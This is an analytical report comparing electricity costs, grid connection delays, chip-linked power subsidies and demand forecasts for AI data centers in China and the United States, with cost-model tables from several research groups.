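An estimate of savings in Ulanqab also looks too high. Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, quotes an Alibaba Cloud manager as estimating that a data center there saves 5 billion yuan ($741.5 million) a year compared with one of the same size elsewhere. China Policy specifies a 1-gigawatt site and a comparison with the developed coast. Such a site uses about 8.8 billion kWh a year, so it would have to save 0.57 yuan per kWh, which implies a coastal price of about 0.90 yuan. At Jiangsu's price of 0.61 yuan, the saving is about 2.5 billion yuan a year. Even at Beijing's standard price for the largest users, 0.718 yuan, it is no more than 3.7 billion. Better cooling in the colder climate could add to the saving, but probably not enough to reach 5 billion. Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of Ulanqab's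 data centers and has an interest in promoting the city.

Private contracts make all these comparisons uncertain. American technology companies buy a lot of power under long agreements with wind, solar and nuclear plants, and they seldom disclose the price. Chinese cities also negotiate with individual investors. A company may accept a higher electricity price in return for free land or an earlier connection. Cheap electricity in western China also brings other costs. Zhao and colleagues point out that a company loses money if it saves one dollar on power but spends two sending data across the country.

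### Discounts for using Chinese chips

Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered the electricity discounts for Chinese chips that Jensen Huang complained of, which were worth up to half of a large data center's bill, the *Financial Times* reported on November 4, 2025. The stated reason, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, was that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had complained to regulators about higher power costs after switching to chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Local governments then competed for their projects with cheap power and cash. The cash alone could pay for about a year of running a data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*.

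The discount roughly offsets the extra electricity that domestic chips use, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity* relays that domestic chips were 30 to 50 percent less power-efficient than the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If that means 30 to 50 percent less computing per kWh, the same work takes 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity, and the full discount, which halves the price, at least cancels the difference. If it means 30 to 50 percent more electricity for the same work, a company with the full discount would pay 25 to 35 percent less for electricity than if it used the H20 at the full electricity price.

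Cheap power also suits Huawei's strategy of linking more chips together to make up for each chip's weaker performance. Trivium China (2025) argues that cheap power lets Huawei avoid engineering problems that Nvidia has to solve, and that China will build AI data centers faster once its chip supply improves. Until then, the discount mainly affects which chips companies buy.

The discount may also matter less than its size suggests. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) notes that new data centers with state funding already had to use domestic chips, so the discount compensated them for doing so. It could change which chips a data center buys only at privately funded sites with access to Nvidia chips.

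The reported price also doesn't match ordinary business prices. Tom's Hardware gives it as 0.4 yuan per kWh after a 50 percent discount, which implies a full price of 0.8 yuan. China Briefing lists ordinary business prices of 0.62 to 0.74 yuan for Guizhou and eastern Inner Mongolia in May 2025. Reducing those to 0.4 yuan takes a discount of 35 to 46 percent, so 50 percent was probably the maximum discount, not the typical one.

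It is unclear whether the discounts continue. The many articles about them repeat a single *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources, and TechRadar's *China offers Alibaba and other domestic giants half-price data center energy* found no official confirmation at the time. Later evidence shows that data centers still get cheap power, but not that the chip condition still applies. In May 2026, a China Mobile manager told China Electronics News (2026) that data centers in Qingyang, in Gansu, paid a steady 0.398 yuan per kWh. That is almost exactly the reported discount price, but the manager credited a direct supply of wind and solar power and did not mention chips. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, also offers computing companies rewards for their electricity use, according to Zhang and Xu (2026), who do not mention a chip condition either.

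Official documents tie other subsidies to domestic chips. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南* offers cloud companies refunds of up to 10 percent of their spending on servers with Chinese AI chips, capped at 10 million yuan a year per company. It is therefore plausible that power discounts carry the same condition, but their current terms are not public.

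### Surplus power or policy

A low electricity price is not proof of a government subsidy, because it can also reflect surplus power. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026) finds that the largest data center clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, among the regions where the grid most often has to turn away wind and solar power. A wind farm that would otherwise stop its turbines gains from selling at almost any price. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that China treats data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply".

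In June 2024, Inner Mongolia's government promised to keep electricity cheap for data centers in its main cluster, which includes part of Ulanqab. It encouraged them to sign multi-year contracts with wind and solar companies, and offered the largest projects rights to develop renewable power. The policy runs until June 2027. The published version, which officials abridged, contains no condition about chips. Other rules raise costs. New data centers in the national computing hubs must get 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, and green power trades at a premium.

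A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing data centers with other large customers on the same grid that also draw steady power around the clock, such as aluminum smelters. If both pay 0.32 yuan, surplus power is the likely reason, but if the smelters pay 0.42, officials are probably favoring data centers. The researcher could also track the price as demand grows. Caixin Global reports that data centers in Ulanqab used 85 percent more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If that growth continues, the surplus should shrink and the price should rise, unless the government holds it down.

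### Who pays for the American grid

In the United States, the dispute is about whether households pay for the data centers' electricity. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that wholesale power near data centers cost as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier. That comparison exaggerates the increase because the pandemic had made fuel prices and demand unusually low in 2020. Three Democratic senators opened an investigation into technology companies, saying that data centers had caused nearby residential bills to "skyrocket". *AI is not hiking your electricity bill*, published in the newsletter murmurationstwo, attributes higher bills to inflation and the cost of the climate transition instead.

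Both sides can find support because a large new customer can raise or lower other people's bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its lines and other fixed costs and sells 10 billion kWh, so those costs add 10 cents to each kWh. A data center then buys another 5 billion kWh. The average falls to 8 cents if serving the data center requires $200 million a year of new equipment, but rises to 12 cents if it requires $800 million, because households then help pay for lines they did not need.

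Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller increases in retail prices. But that was mostly before the current wave of AI data centers, and many grids then had spare capacity.

In PJM, where capacity is short, the independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the capacity auction for the year starting in June 2025. Households and other businesses pay much of that increase, but it does not subsidize AI companies' electricity, because data centers pay the higher price too and the money goes to power plant owners. Other customers do subsidize a data center when a utility builds equipment for it and spreads the cost over all its customers, or when the data center never arrives and they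 are left paying for the equipment.

States have begun writing special tariffs, or sets of rates and conditions, to prevent this. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission required new large data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. After the tariff took effect, requests to connect data centers fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests many of the earlier requests were speculative.

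Virginia's regulator approved a similar tariff for Dominion Energy in November 2025. From 2027, new customers that need 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the delivery capacity and 60 percent of the generating capacity they reserve. The state's new tax on data centers' electricity use will raise their bills further.

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI also signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to build or buy the generation their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades that serve them. The pledge is voluntary, and state commissions still have to decide which upgrades serve a data center and which serve everyone. Even a company that pays for its own substation and power can raise other customers' bills by contracting with an existing power plant and leaving less capacity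 for them.

In China, by contrast, the government usually charges industry more for electricity to help keep household tariffs low. A discount for a data center reduces its contribution, so a local government, a state-owned power company or other industrial customers must make up the difference. The reports on the chip discounts attribute them to local governments but do not identify which budgets pay for them.

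## How fast each country can supply power

A low price does not help a developer who has to wait years for a connection to the grid. China has a larger power system than the United States and is expanding it faster. It generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, Yew and Wen report, while the United States generated about 4.4 trillion. China added 543 GW of capacity that year, up from 429 GW in 2024, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026).

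The Chinese government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 would raise total capacity from 3,890 GW to 5,400 GW, or by about 300 GW a year. That is well below the pace of 2025, and forecasters expect China to exceed it. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research service, projects 3,400 GW of additions over five years. China met its previous 2030 target for wind and solar six years early (Patel and Liu, 2026, *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change*).

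BloombergNEF projects that China will add almost six times as much power capacity as the United States, which implies US additions of roughly 115 GW a year. In 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to aim for 100 GW a year. If the projection is right, the United States will exceed that target and still fall further behind China, though BloombergNEF's figure may include batteries and small solar systems that OpenAI left out.

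### Why the totals overstate what a data center can use

Much of the new Chinese capacity will stand idle for most of the year. Under the energy plan, wind and solar would make up more than half of China's capacity in 2030 but generate only about 30 percent of its electricity.

Grid planners count only part of wind and solar capacity toward meeting peak demand. The US grid operator PJM sets the percentage it counts for each type of plant by how much that type reduces the risk of a shortage, according to an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026). China plans to add about 960 GW of wind and solar by 2030, according to PolicyCN's *15th 5-year plan for renewables shifts focus from capacity to consumption*. If half of that were onshore wind and half solar, only about 225 GW would count under PJM's percentages. However, those percentages reflect American weather and demand.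 China also plans to more than double its batteries and other new forms of storage to 300 GW, which can shift midday solar power to the evening.

Chinese planners make a similar downward adjustment. Their power-system plan for 2026 to 2030 expects non-fossil plants to make up 65 percent of capacity in 2030, but puts their "support level" at about 40 percent. The plan does not define the term, which probably refers to how much these plants contribute when demand peaks.

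A data center cannot use even a dependable power supply if the nearby lines are full. In Texas, 42 percent of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. Yet by October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to the state's main grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) uses such figures to argue that America has enough electricity for AI but cannot get it to the right places.

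Data centers also put less strain on China's power system. They used about 170 billion kWh there in 2025, or 1.6 percent of national consumption, Li reports. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) puts American data centers' use at 192 billion kWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent. It projects that they will account for a third of the growth in American demand by 2030. BloombergNEF puts data centers' share of demand growth at 38 percent in the United States and 6 percent in China, where factories and electric cars add more to demand.

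### From a site to running chips

Developers use "time to power" to mean the time from a data center's approval to the day its chips start running. In both countries, they need a site, permits, a grid study, transformers, a substation and a power line, but how long the steps take differs by country.

An American developer first secures land and local permits, which a county or town can refuse. In China, local officials often help developers with land, but developers must still pass a government review of energy use and carbon emissions. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Rystad Energy, reports that new large data centers there need a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or lower, or 1.2 in the national computing hubs. PUE is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses.

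In the United States, the next step is a grid study, in which engineers simulate power flows at peak demand with the new data center added. If a line or transformer would overload, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost, and the developer either agrees to pay or withdraws. If the developer withdraws, engineers may have to redo later studies that assumed the upgrade would be built. When developers cannot predict the cost or the wait, they file requests in several places for the same project, which lengthens the queue further.

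The best American data on connection times is for power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue to data centers. In 2023, the median time from request to signed agreement was 34 months, and the median full wait for a connection was 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005. A data center's wait may be shorter or longer, so these medians are a rough guide at best. The main evidence for China is expert opinion. The energy analyst David Fishman told Bloomberg that connecting a new data center is "a non-issue in China".

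Waiting times for transformers, which change the voltage of the power, give a more reliable comparison. In *Powering China's data centres*, from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Flowers and Thompson report that buyers in July 2025 waited an average of 143 weeks for a transformer in the United States and 48 weeks for a domestic one in China. If an American grid study takes one year, a developer who orders the transformer after the study waits about three years and nine months in total. Ordering it on the first day of the study saves a year, but the developer may then own a transformer for a site that cannot connect. In China, a transformer ordered on the first day of a year-long study would arrive before the study finished.

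The substation that houses the transformer may need only a short line to a grid with spare capacity. If the region needs a major new transmission line, building it takes four to eight years in advanced economies, the International Energy Agency estimates. New generation also takes time. An onshore wind farm takes about two years to develop in China and five in the United States, and a large solar farm takes half as long in China as in the United States. Flowers and Thompson warned that American gas plants proposed in mid-2025 were unlikely to run before 2030.

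China spends heavily to supply power quickly. State Grid, the larger of its two main grid companies, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, according to the International Energy Agency's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026).

### How China plans power and computing together

In 2022, China launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing," a program to move computing work west, with eight national hubs, some near the big eastern cities. Companies including ByteDance and Huawei have secured about 10 GW of projects in Ulanqab alone, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. Electricity use by computing centers in the eight hubs grew by an average of about 39.5 percent a year over the previous three years, People's Daily reported in May 2026, citing the National Energy Administration. In the Inner Mongolia hub, the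 rate was 66.5 percent.

The program does not account for all of this growth. The hub around Beijing also grew by 33.3 percent a year, and customers there would have wanted more computing even without any plan. Inner Mongolia's much faster growth is better evidence that companies are moving west, though cheap power would have attracted some of them anyway. The east will remain important. Flowers and Thompson expect Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang to use 148 billion kWh for data centers in 2030, nearly a third of their national forecast.

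The Chinese state sends power from the west of the country to the east over ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose little electricity over long distances. China had 43 of these lines in service by July 2026. Its energy plan would raise west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 GW to more than 420 GW by 2030.

That plan, published in June 2026, is the first Chinese national energy plan to mention computing power, according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan*. It directs officials to locate large renewable projects and computing hubs together and encourages direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centers. Press reports put the growth in computing's electricity demand at more than 100 billion kWh a year through 2030. But neither the energy plan nor the power-system plan sets a target for that demand or reserves any electricity for it.

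China also has bottlenecks. Trivium China (2026) says grid capacity and the power system's limited flexibility are probably the biggest constraints on cutting the country's emissions. These constraints could also slow data centers in the hubs, which have to get most of their power from renewable sources.

### American rules, emergency orders and local votes

Washington has less control over grid connections because local governments approve buildings and states regulate most utilities. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer federal land for them. The order can help a project that needs a federal permit, but it does not shorten a utility's grid study.

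In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to speed up connections to the interstate transmission system for customers of 20 megawatts or more. According to White & Case, it wanted grid operators to study these customers together with new power plants and charge the customers for all the upgrades they require. PJM (2025) warned that the new process could cause its own delays and disrupt the existing queue for power plants.

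*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did less than the administration wanted. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules, and proposed to define a large customer as one that needs at least 50 megawatts. The orders themselves changed no rules. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

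Some regions had already begun to speed up connections. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, adopted a study process in January 2026 that should produce connection decisions within 90 days. Data centers that accept power interruptions can also connect before the necessary grid upgrades are ready, under an arrangement lasting up to seven years. PJM now has a fast track for up to ten large power plants a year. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes these changes. Most of them are too new to have a track record of connecting data centers.

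FERC rejected most of PJM's broader reform on October 9. The plan would have let PJM cut power to data centers that had not arranged matching new generation, and FERC found that this part intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM proposed to study data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). More than a year after the Energy Department's request, the largest American grid still had no settled process for connecting data centers.

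The Energy Department has also used emergency powers to keep old power plants open. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, days before its owner planned to close it, and later renewed the order. Such orders preserve supply for the hours of highest demand, but they don't help a data center that is waiting for a substation.

Meanwhile, local opposition has grown. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction in various ways. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Each vote binds only one community, so a developer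 can go elsewhere. But places with spare grid capacity are scarce, and a developer who moves may have to join the back of another queue.

Li cites research showing that community resistance blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars of American projects in 2025. Chinese companies face little of this opposition, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026). Chinese residents have no comparable vote, so the lack of open resistance does not prove that they approve.

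### How the forecasts hold up

Forecasts of data center demand in 2030 differ widely, especially for China.

| Forecast for 2030 | Electricity used by data centers | Share of national total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Selvaraju and colleagues (Rystad), 2026 | 289 billion kWh | 2.3% | Announced projects |
| China: Flowers and Thompson (Wood Mackenzie), 2025 | 479 billion kWh | About 3.5% | Consultancy's base case |
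| China: official projection reported by Li, 2026 | About 800 billion kWh | About 6% | Not stated |
| US: Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 649 billion kWh (range 521–843) | 11.8% | Equipment shipments and power use |

Rystad expects Chinese data center capacity to grow from 32 GW at the end of 2025 to 60 GW by 2030. The forecast counts only announced projects, and Rystad says more will probably follow, so 60 GW is closer to a minimum than a central estimate. The forecast also starts from a lower base than the official data. Rystad's growth rate implies that Chinese data centers used about 120 billion kWh in 2025, while the official figure is 170 billion. The official projection of 800 billion kWh for 2030 is incompatible with Rystad's forecast, because 60 GW of data centers running at full power all year would use only 526 billion kWh. Using 800 billion would take at least 91 GW. Rystad sells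 research to energy companies, and Chinese energy officials are seeking investment in a much larger system, so both have a stake in their forecasts.

Goldman Sachs predicted in November 2025 that China would have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, more than three times the roughly 120 GW that the world's data centers would need. Goldman called this "effective" capacity, which suggests that the figure discounts wind and solar. Interactive Brokers, quoting Goldman's note, adds that the spare capacity would equal 25 percent of China's peak summer demand, which implies a peak of about 1,600 GW.

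China's power-system plan is more cautious. It puts the national supply adequacy ratio below 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target above 1.1 for 2030. If this ratio is dependable supply divided by peak demand, as seems likely, the target requires a margin of only 160 GW over Goldman's figure for peak demand. China could well exceed that minimum, as it has exceeded others. But a margin of less than 10 percent in 2025 fits poorly with Goldman's claim that China "already has major power spare capacity". The spare power would also have to serve factories and cities, and some of it would be far from any data center.

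By contrast, a Goldman analyst said in January 2026 that almost all American grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). Like other investment banks, Goldman earns fees from financing power plants and data centers, and warnings of a shortage can encourage such deals.

Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast that American data centers would be 44 GW short of power by 2028 is hard to take literally. That shortfall is about as large as all the American AI data centers planned over the three years from April 2026, which the bank UBS put at 40 to 45 GW, according to Yicai Global's *UBS Lifts China Power Demand Growth Forecast to 8%*. It is also larger than the growth in data centers' average demand that Smith and colleagues expect between 2024 and 2028, which is 31 GW, although a data center needs a connection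 larger than its average draw. The forecast compares developers' plans with expected supply. Developers who cannot get power will cancel, delay or move their projects, so a 44 GW shortfall may never appear in records of actual demand.

UBS counted only 5 to 6 GW of planned AI data centers in China over the same three years, about an eighth of the American figure. China has more spare electricity than the United States, so spare electricity alone is not enough to produce AI data centers.

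Earlier forecasts have a mixed record:

- Goldman Sachs expected Chinese data center capacity to reach 30 GW in 2025. Rystad's count for the end of that year is 32 GW, a close match if the two firms define capacity in the same way.
- Berkeley Lab predicted in 2024 that American data centers would use 325 to 580 billion kWh in 2028. Its new central estimate of 464 billion is in the middle of that range. But its estimate for 2024 is now at the low end of what it expected, mainly because companies shipped fewer AI chips than earlier data had shown.
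- OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Builders still have time, but they would have to add about 3 GW a year.

Forecasts that count equipment therefore deserve more trust than totals of announced projects or connection requests. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, David Mytton recalls reviewing 258 older estimates of data center energy use and finding only two reliable sources, one of them Berkeley Lab. But the lab's model has a large gap because it assumes the grid can power every server that companies install.

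Requests to connect to the grid are the least reliable guide to a power shortage. Li reports that Wood Mackenzie expects American grid operators to serve only about 28 percent of the more than 1,000 GW that data centers have requested. But that share is about 280 GW, nearly four times the average power that Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to draw in 2030, so the unserved requests don't by themselves show a severe shortage.

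### Paying to avoid the wait

American developers have so far found power when they were willing to pay for it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that this will probably continue because energy costs little compared with chips. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. According to Works in Progress, the Memphis grid could supply only 8 megawatts when the company's site there opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines and planned to keep them as backup once the grid could meet the site's demand. Li reports that Amazon is developing a data center in Texas on a site with its own 7.65-gigawatt gas plant and no grid connection.

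Developers can also offer to use less power at critical moments. A Duke University study, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, argues that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if they cut their annual energy use by 0.25 percent, all of it during peaks. That cut equals about 22 hours a year with the power off, or 44 hours at half power. Developers would lose very little computing, but their equipment and software would have to reduce power safely during a training run. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Even if the country as a whole has 76 GW available, a particular substation may not have room.

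Other experts see power as the limit on growth right now. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that the time it takes to get power sets the pace for American AI companies: "It's not chip availability, it's availability of power." The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a company that rents turbines when its grid connection is late does get power, but it pays more and spends months arranging it. The turbines may also harm nearby residents. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighborhoods near xAI's turbines.

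xAI's experience shows what money can do for one site of a few hundred megawatts. It is weaker evidence about an industry trying to add 40 GW in three years, because many companies would then need turbines at once. Size could become a problem too. Ostrovsky estimates that training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers could divide the training among several data centers, but each would still need its own supply. Until manufacturers make more turbines, a developer who pays extra for an early delivery mostly pushes another buyer back in the queue.

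## What cost models say about electricity, tax breaks and delay

Developers who rent gas turbines pay more for electricity to open early. Whether that makes sense depends on how electricity compares with a data center's other costs, and on how much the site would have earned during a delay. Several research groups have modeled a typical site, and in their models electricity is a small share of the total cost. In the one model that prices a delay, waiting a year costs more than either a doubling of electricity prices or the loss of state tax breaks, although that ranking depends heavily on what the site can charge for compute.

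### Electricity in the yearly cost

Epoch AI modeled an American data center with 1 GW of computing equipment, running entirely on grid power. A large technology company owns it and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 chips. The yearly electricity bill is

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents per kWh ≈ $590 million

The 1.14 is the site's PUE, and 0.71 is the average share of full power that the equipment draws. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, so electricity is about 7 percent of the total. Halving the electricity price would save $295 million a year, or 3.5 percent of the total. Electricity's share in Zhongwei was far higher because it was measured against operating costs only.

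To spread the price of servers over their useful life, Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor. This is the share of the purchase price that the owner must earn back each year to replace the equipment and make a normal return on the money. For a return r and a life of n years,

factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI multiplies the purchase price of servers by 0.24 to get their annual cost, which corresponds to a 7 percent return and a five-year life. Every $1 billion of servers therefore costs $240 million a year. A three-year life raises the factor to 0.38, and a seven-year life lowers it to 0.19. Epoch AI's total would be about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. The electricity bill stays the same, so it makes up 4.5 percent of the first total and 8.4 percent of the second. The $6 billion difference between the totals is about twenty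 times what half-price electricity would save.

Other estimates of the electricity bill are higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the research firm Bernstein puts it at about $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt. Bernstein uses a price of 15 cents per kWh, nearly twice Epoch AI's, and its total matches a site that draws a constant 1 GW all year. Those two differences account for the whole gap. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn also expects a $1.3 billion bill for a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn expects the hardware to lose six times as much in value each year. Even on its figures, halving the electricity price would cut the two costs combined by only about 7 percent.

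### Cheap power for less efficient chips

Chinese data centers that use domestic chips need more electricity for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, draws an estimated 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The Huawei system also does more work, about 300 PFLOPS (quadrillion arithmetic operations per second) compared with roughly 180, so it uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation.

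With electricity at half the American price, the electricity bill for a given amount of computing is therefore 25 percent higher than in the United States (2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25). Electricity would have to be 60 percent cheaper than in the United States for the bills to match. The 2.5 is approximate, since the report's own subtitle gives 2.6 and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3. Across that range, the bill with half-price electricity is 15 to 30 percent higher than the American one.

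This is a small financial handicap. A Chinese owner who matched the output of Epoch AI's site with Huawei systems and half-price power would pay about $740 million a year for electricity instead of $590 million, and the extra $150 million is less than 2 percent of the American site's yearly cost. The physical requirements are a much bigger handicap, because the equipment would need 2.5 GW instead of 1 GW and about three Ascend chips for each Nvidia chip. Patel and colleagues argue that China can supply the power but struggles to supply the chips.

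The much smaller gap of 30 to 50 percent that the *Financial Times* reported comes from a different comparison. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry* explains that Chinese chips need that much more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens. The H20 is a lower standard because it is weaker than the chips in a GB200 system. The comparison also counts tokens rather than arithmetic operations, and a chip that generates text often has to wait for data from its memory. Huawei's system needs only 1.9 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same memory speed, so at half price its electricity bill is 5 percent below the American one. Discounted power can therefore make up for Huawei's inefficiency in work limited by memory speed, but not in work limited by arithmetic.

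Weijin Research argued that inefficient domestic hardware raises China's cost per token (*AI's Bottleneck Is Power*, translated by ruima). That is probably right, but most of the extra cost comes from buying the hardware rather than powering it.

### An American site and a Chinese site

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares 400-megawatt data centers in the two countries over three years. Cooling and ordinary processors use some of the power in each, leaving about 312 megawatts for AI systems, enough for 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks or 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. A third scenario is a Chinese data center using Nvidia's H200, an older chip that the United States now lets some Chinese buyers apply to import.

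| | US site, Nvidia GB200 | Chinese site, Huawei | Chinese site, Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity, three years | $0.57 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Staff, three years | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $7.0 billion | $16.6 billion |
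| Usable output, PFLOPS | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Cost per PFLOPS | $42,000 | $55,000 | $73,000 |

The last row shows ChinaTalk's cost figures divided by its output figures, using its stated electricity prices of 9 cents per kWh in the United States and 6 cents in China. The Huawei site costs a third less than the U.S. site but produces about half as much compute, so each PFLOPS costs 31 percent more. Construction is $1.6 billion cheaper in China but still costs more per PFLOPS, because the building holds so much less compute. If the Chinese government provided the site's electricity for free, a PFLOPS would still cost about $51,600, 24 percent more than in the United States.

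In ChinaTalk's figures, a PFLOPS costs 76 percent more at the H200 site than at the American one, which contradicts its conclusion that H200 chips would bring China to a similar output per dollar. The H200 site does come close in total output, at 91 percent of the American level. The price of an H200 server is uncertain. ChinaTalk uses $450,000 and gives a range of $322,500 to $500,000. Even at the bottom of that range, a PFLOPS costs about $57,000, still more than at the American site. To match the American cost, a server would have to sell for about $207,000, less than the $215,000 ChinaTalk gives for the eight-chip board inside it.

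At these prices, compute from H200s also costs more than compute from Huawei's systems. Chinese developers would still want H200s because they cannot get enough Huawei systems, as ChinaTalk also notes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. At ChinaTalk's server price, that many chips would cost about $170 billion, more than three times the combined annual capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A bulk discount would reduce the total, but a lack of capital could still limit purchases once the chips were available.

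The American cost advantage over the Huawei site is uncertain because ChinaTalk may have set Nvidia's prices too low. A reader pointed out that its figures imply about $26 billion for a 1 GW data center, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang talks of $40 billion to $60 billion. Foxconn's figure of $47 billion is for a newer generation of chips, so it is only a rough comparison. If a GB200 rack cost $4.1 million instead of $2.6 million and Huawei's price stayed the same, the two sites would have equal costs per PFLOPS. ChinaTalk cites a margin of error of about 10 percent for the prices of these systems, which would not be enough to close the gap, but it also says that hardware prices are highly variable and not public.

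Two other choices in the comparison favor China. ChinaTalk counts the full cost of construction against three years of use, although a building lasts much longer than its chips. If the building lasts twelve years and only a quarter of its cost is counted, the Huawei site's disadvantage grows from 31 to 37 percent.

The comparison depends more on how output is measured. ChinaTalk multiplies each system's memory speed by 200 operations per byte of data, a typical rate for training. This gives a GB200 rack 115 PFLOPS, compared with its maximum of about 180. Huawei's system has fast memory, so this method lowers its output figure less. If output were measured at maximum arithmetic speed, a PFLOPS would cost about $27,000 at the American site and $45,000 at the Huawei site. Software that makes better use of Nvidia's chips would bring the comparison closer to those figures.

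### What a year's delay costs

ChinaTalk's comparison assumes the sites open on the same day. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, which presents the 100-megawatt cost model that Epoch AI later scaled up, makes the same assumption. It finds that total costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are similar, but leaves out differences in how long a large site waits to connect to the grid.

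A model from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, also accounts for delay. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the value of a 100-megawatt data center with GB200 chips over twelve years, plus the value of the business afterward. It subtracts the cost of building, equipping and running the site from the expected rental income, and discounts future sums by 6 percent a year after inflation. It values an American site at roughly $10 billion, then changes one assumption at a time.

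| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening 12 months late | $543 million |
| Opening 6 months late | $353 million |
| Opening 3 months late | $178 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
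| Immediate tax write-off for equipment ends | $61 million |

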